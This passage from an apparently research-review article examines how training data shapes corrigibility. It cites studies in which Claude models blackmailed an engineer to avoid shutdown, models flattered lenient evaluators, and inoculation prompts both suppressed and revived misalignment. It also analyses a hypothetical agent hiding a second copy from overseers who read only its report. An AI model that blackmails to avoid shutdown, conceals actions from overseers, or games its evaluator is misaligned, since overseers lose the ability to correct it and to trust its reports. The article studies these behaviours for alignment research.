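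This is a problem for corrigibility training because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train agents, and a system's ability to state what it should do again poorly predicted what it did.

### Advice about someone else's dilemma

Anthropic's experience with Claude suggests that the content of the examples can matter as much as the documents. In tests like the one with the email agent, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix this. The company first trained the model on tens of thousands of made-up situations similar to the tests, in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests after different kinds of training.

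| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0 | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the model doesn't misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user asks for ethical advice | 3 million | about 1% |

All the data in the second row showed good behaviour in situations very similar to the tests, but it barely helped. Adding reasons helped far more.

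The last row is the most interesting because the user faces the dilemma. The assistant only gives advice and never uses a tool or acts for itself. The company had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution more closely. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues then ran an automated assessment of misconduct in a wider range of situations. Training on situations like the tests had not reduced misconduct there, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on test-like situations, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models that had not. Test-like data fit both "behave ethically" and "behave ethically when the situation looks like this". After training on such data, a low test score is also weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

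Reasons are probably not the whole explanation. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned a small model on mathematics answers that ended with the result in a box. The model then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of question. When each training answer began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But a neutral sentence that never mentions boxes gave 62.5%, which the researchers can't explain. Baines and colleagues added short remarks about the Charter to their ambiguous examples, which made little difference. A sentence that names a motive may therefore have much less effect than the long, carefully rewritten explanations in Anthropic's data.

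Anthropic also used midtraining on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI systems, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

### When the later training is about something else

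OpenAI's March 2026 post *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much less encouraging result. The company trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents in which AI systems behave well, and a second copy on the same number of documents in which they behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

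On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the earlier academic study that supplied the documents. On more realistic conversations, the two midtrained copies mostly scored about the same, and at least as well as the third copy. On tests where the model acts as an agent, all three had indistinguishable average scores. In one set of conversations about human well-being, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply make AI alignment more prominent to the model.

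Anthropic and OpenAI tested different things. Anthropic's documents explained a particular set of values, and its later training rewarded behaviour that agreed with them. OpenAI's documents contained stories about AI systems in general, and its later training did not draw on them. Li and colleagues also found that documents had little effect without fine-tuning that put them into practice. The results are therefore compatible if midtraining mainly affects how a model interprets later examples of the same behaviour. OpenAI notes that it tried only one kind of document, and that midtraining might make a model better at recognising tests without making it better behaved.

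### A prompt that accounts for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting changes the prompt during fine-tuning but leaves the examples unchanged. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with school mathematics questions whose answers are always in Spanish and in capital letters. To teach only the capitals, developers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and remove it afterwards. GPT-4.1 trained this way answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to speak Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

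Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. To use made-up numbers, a model might assign a probability of 0.001 to a Spanish answer to an English question, for a loss of 6.9. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.95, the loss is only 0.05. Making the model speak Spanish in general would then reduce the loss very little.

The technique also works on more harmful traits. Models trained on code with security flaws sometimes start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples greatly reduced such answers, and the models still learned to write the flawed code.

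The unwanted behaviour can return, however, when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 11% of the time without inoculation. With inoculation, the rate fell to 2% when the models had no special prompt, but was up to 13% under some test prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a method that combines inoculation with midtraining. Even prompts that negated the original instruction often brought the behaviour back.

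For corrigibility labels, developers might put a line before each record stating that the reviewer reads only the closing report and accepts anything that looks clean. The prompt would then lead the model to expect records like the ten with a hidden second copy, so training on them should do less to teach concealment in general. Developers wouldn't have to find those ten records first. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, a suitable prompt neutralised planted bad examples without identifying them.

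But a deployed system might easily learn from its instructions or emails that nobody reads the logs on the second machine. That information would resemble the training prompt, so concealment might return just when the overseer cannot notice it.

### Describing a stricter evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling the model how good its evaluator is. Each training example comes with a description of its evaluator, including the evaluator's weaknesses. When the model is deployed, the developers describe a better evaluator than any in the training data and hope the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

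They tried this with a model that checks a user's answer to a simple addition problem. A score *s* represents how easily flattery sways the evaluator:

| | Model tells the user the answer is right | Model tells the user the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user's answer is right | reward of 1, or *s* if that is larger | 0 |
| The user's answer is wrong | *s* | 1 |

In training, *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If its values are evenly spread, they average 1, so a model that ignores the evaluator earns as much reward by agreeing with every user as by checking the sum. A model that uses the evaluator's description can earn more by being honest when *s* is below 1 and flattering the user when it is above 1. The researchers then gave the model a description of an evaluator with *s* = 0, stricter than any in training.

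Models trained without descriptions accepted 47.9% of wrong answers, and models trained with them accepted 21.6% on average. Only six of the nine runs with descriptions learned to respond to the description, and the other three stayed about as flattering as the original model. In a second experiment, on political writing, the method raised a measure of even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8% in models trained only on slanted articles. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the method recovered less than half of the loss. Both experiments are small and use single questions with simple answers.

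Developers could tell the model that the ten misjudged records were judged by someone who read only the report, and later tell it that its overseer reads every log. This method fits awkwardly with corrigibility because it deliberately trains the model to seek reward by acting on its beliefs about its evaluator. The model would resemble Christiano's Arthur, who aims at the rating that Hugh would give on reflection. The result would depend on the model accepting the description of its overseer. If it found out that its real overseer was a hurried person with one report, its training could have taught it exactly how to behave for such a person. Developers would also need records judged by overseers of differing quality, and enough information about each overseer to describe them accurately.

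### Ten records in a thousand

The ten misjudged records in the corrigibility data would act like the 164 profit examples. They are the only records on which corrigibility and the overseer's approval differ, and all ten favour approval. If developers midtrained a model on documents about corrigibility and then fine-tuned it on these records, the crew experiments suggest that the ten could outweigh the documents.

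Several differences make the comparison uncertain. Ten records are 1% of the data instead of 2%, and far fewer in absolute terms. A conflict example about crews states every price and qualification in a standard form, whereas a model would have to recognise what the ten records have in common. If the model were given only the closing reports, it could not learn from them that hiding a copy is acceptable, though it could still learn to write similar reports. The approval proxy might also be harder for a model to use than a comparison of prices.

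Other differences point the opposite way. The share of approved concealments may not stay at 1%, because an agent in reinforcement learning earns reward for each one. In the crew experiments, reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the documents, even when no examples conflicted with them. Later training on unrelated material can also do damage. When de la Fuente and Conmy continued training models from Li and colleagues' setting on harmless general data, the models sometimes lost their trained resistance to misconduct, although those that had been through midtraining kept it better.

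Examples that give reasons might make the intended rule more durable, as they did for Claude, but Kutasov and colleagues report no test in which a small share of the examples contradicted the reasons. Developers could easily run one by writing 1,000 records in which the system explains why it keeps people informed, replacing ten with approved concealments, and then checking what the trained model does with a second copy that nobody appears to be watching.

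The crew experiments also suggest that correcting the labels of the ten hidden copies would probably do more than adding documents about corrigibility. The model trained only on unrelated text followed the Charter in 37% of conflict cases, and 164 correctly chosen examples raised this to 77%. Midtraining on Charter documents raised it to 90%, but most of that gain vanished when 164 examples favoured the wrong choice. Interviewing the trained model would not reveal whether any misjudged records remained, since the model that had switched to profit still endorsed the Charter in conversation.
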